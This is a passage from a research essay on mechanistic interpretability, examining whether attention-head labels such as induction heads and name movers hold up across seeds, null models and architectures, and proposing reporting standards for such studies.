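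Missed heads cause the opposite problem. If every run has the function but the test finds it only 95 percent of the time, all 50 runs will pass in 8 percent of studies. A few failures are therefore compatible with a universal function. With 47 successes out of 50, the lower bound on the share of runs that have the function is 0.85 before correcting for missed heads and 0.90 after.

Researchers can estimate a from the null models. They could estimate s by running the same search on small models built to contain the function, although heads that perform it may be harder to find in a trained model.

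Adding more runs doesn't correct for a confound that every run shares. In the "lamb" sentences, where previous-token heads also pass, *a* could be close to 1. The bound also applies only to the training recipe that produced the runs, including its data and optimizer. Bali and colleagues found that the optimizer alone can change how reproducible heads are.

### Three labels against the table

The evidence for three well-known labels is uneven, and some cells are still empty.

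| Label | Fresh text | Null models | Ablation | New seeds | New architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Attention pattern holds on stories | Early checkpoints score low | Harms induction, but empty for the nine-seed models | Pattern appears across nine seeds at four sizes | Pattern found in several families |
| Induction head | Often needs a narrower label | One-layer models and early checkpoints lack it | Harms copying; role in few-shot learning disputed | No count for one large-model recipe | Found in many families |
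| Name mover | Copying extends beyond the original task; coverage empty | Whole circuit beats random circuits; random weights empty | Backups hide most of the loss | Empty for the label itself | Found in GPT-2 medium and Pythia |

Previous-token heads have the best evidence across seeds, but for the most modest claim. If all nine runs at each size count as successes, the lower bound is 0.72 per size. Pooling the 36 runs would raise it to 0.92, assuming size makes no difference. But Trott measured only attention and reported scores without a passing threshold.

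For induction heads, the missing count matters less than it might seem. Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, but each had its own starting weights, and induction heads formed in models of many sizes. Later studies found them in several other model families. They would be unlikely to appear so consistently if they depended on a particular random seed. It is less certain what "induction" covers, since heads that pass the standard test can differ in what they match and which earlier token they choose.

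The label "name mover" is accurate on its original sentences but probably too narrow. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found all the parts of the GPT-2 small circuit in GPT-2 medium, with small differences. It also found that part of the circuit does something more general, copying one item from a list of options. One negative mover head in GPT-2 medium lowered the score of the repeated name specifically, whereas the negative mover heads in GPT-2 small attend to all the names.

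He et al. nearly fill the seed cell. They studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differ from each other only in seed. They copied the outputs of a few heads at the last token of one sentence into another sentence with a different right answer, then checked whether the model switched answers. For each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of its 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of sentences.

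All six models chose the right name at least 98.9 percent of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads to make the switch succeed in more than 90 percent of cases, while each of the other five needed two. At a 95 percent threshold, some of those five needed three. In one model, the number of heads needed rose from two to three and then fell back to two during the second half of training.

A small set of heads that can switch the answer appeared in all five seeds, which gives a lower bound of 0.55 on the share of seeds with such a set. But this isn't a count of name movers, because in *Interpretability in the Wild* the S-inhibition heads also act at the last token and steer the answer. Running the original attention and copying tests on the same five models would give that count without any new training.

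### When only one training run exists

For most large models, outsiders have access to only one training run, and the developer may have only one too. One success in one run gives a lower bound of 0.05 on the success rate across runs, which is almost no evidence of universality. Researchers can still test whether the label is accurate by using fresh text, interventions and null models that need no retraining.

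For seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues registered claims that a certain number of heads was enough for a task, along with the expected number of tests. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, and the number of tests fell within the registered 80 percent range for 89 percent of them. These claims concern which heads carry an answer in one particular model and do not establish what function each head performs.

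Other sizes of the same model are an imperfect substitute for new seeds. In one model family, He and colleagues confirmed that recalling a country's capital takes exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model but three in both the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. Since size and seed both differ, the comparison can't show which caused the difference. Fine-tuned versions and later checkpoints are even weaker substitutes, because they inherit their heads from the same original run.

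A better option is to train several small models on the large model's recipe, each with a different seed, and look for the labelled function in them. If it recurs, it is more plausible that it would also recur if the large model were retrained, although this method can't test functions that appear only at scale. Trott points researchers to open model families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and argues that the field needs more models trained under controlled conditions.

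### Reporting standards and registered studies

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no widely enforced standard for checking experiments. They cite the dispute over whether small networks trained on group operations multiply matrices or use cosets. Both original papers passed peer review, but a third paper concluded that each was partly right and that differences in method had made their results hard to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications and negative results, from which guidelines could develop. Their initial guidelines include using null baselines, sampling data at random and reporting failed cases.

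In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that any paper making a causal claim should state its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They report the same result for a set of 30 papers, but this adds little evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and any such section would have been in the main text.

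Checklists can catch simpler failures. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) uses yes-or-no questions to evaluate interpretability studies, including some by AI agents. One study claimed its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance.

Few registered studies concern attention heads. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), which tests the behavior of small language models, fixed four hypotheses in advance and required each to hold in all nine training settings. One of its tests compares five pairs of results, one pair per seed. With so few pairs, a one-sided test can reach the 5 percent level only if all five seeds agree, and a two-sided test can't reach it at all. Researchers planning a study with five runs would benefit from doing this calculation before training.

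He et al. registered claims about sets of heads, and Quirke registered validity checks for some of the experiments. Neither study fixed a functional label first and then looked for it in newly trained models. Doing so would be practical for small models, since Bali et al. have already trained each of 24 designs 50 times.
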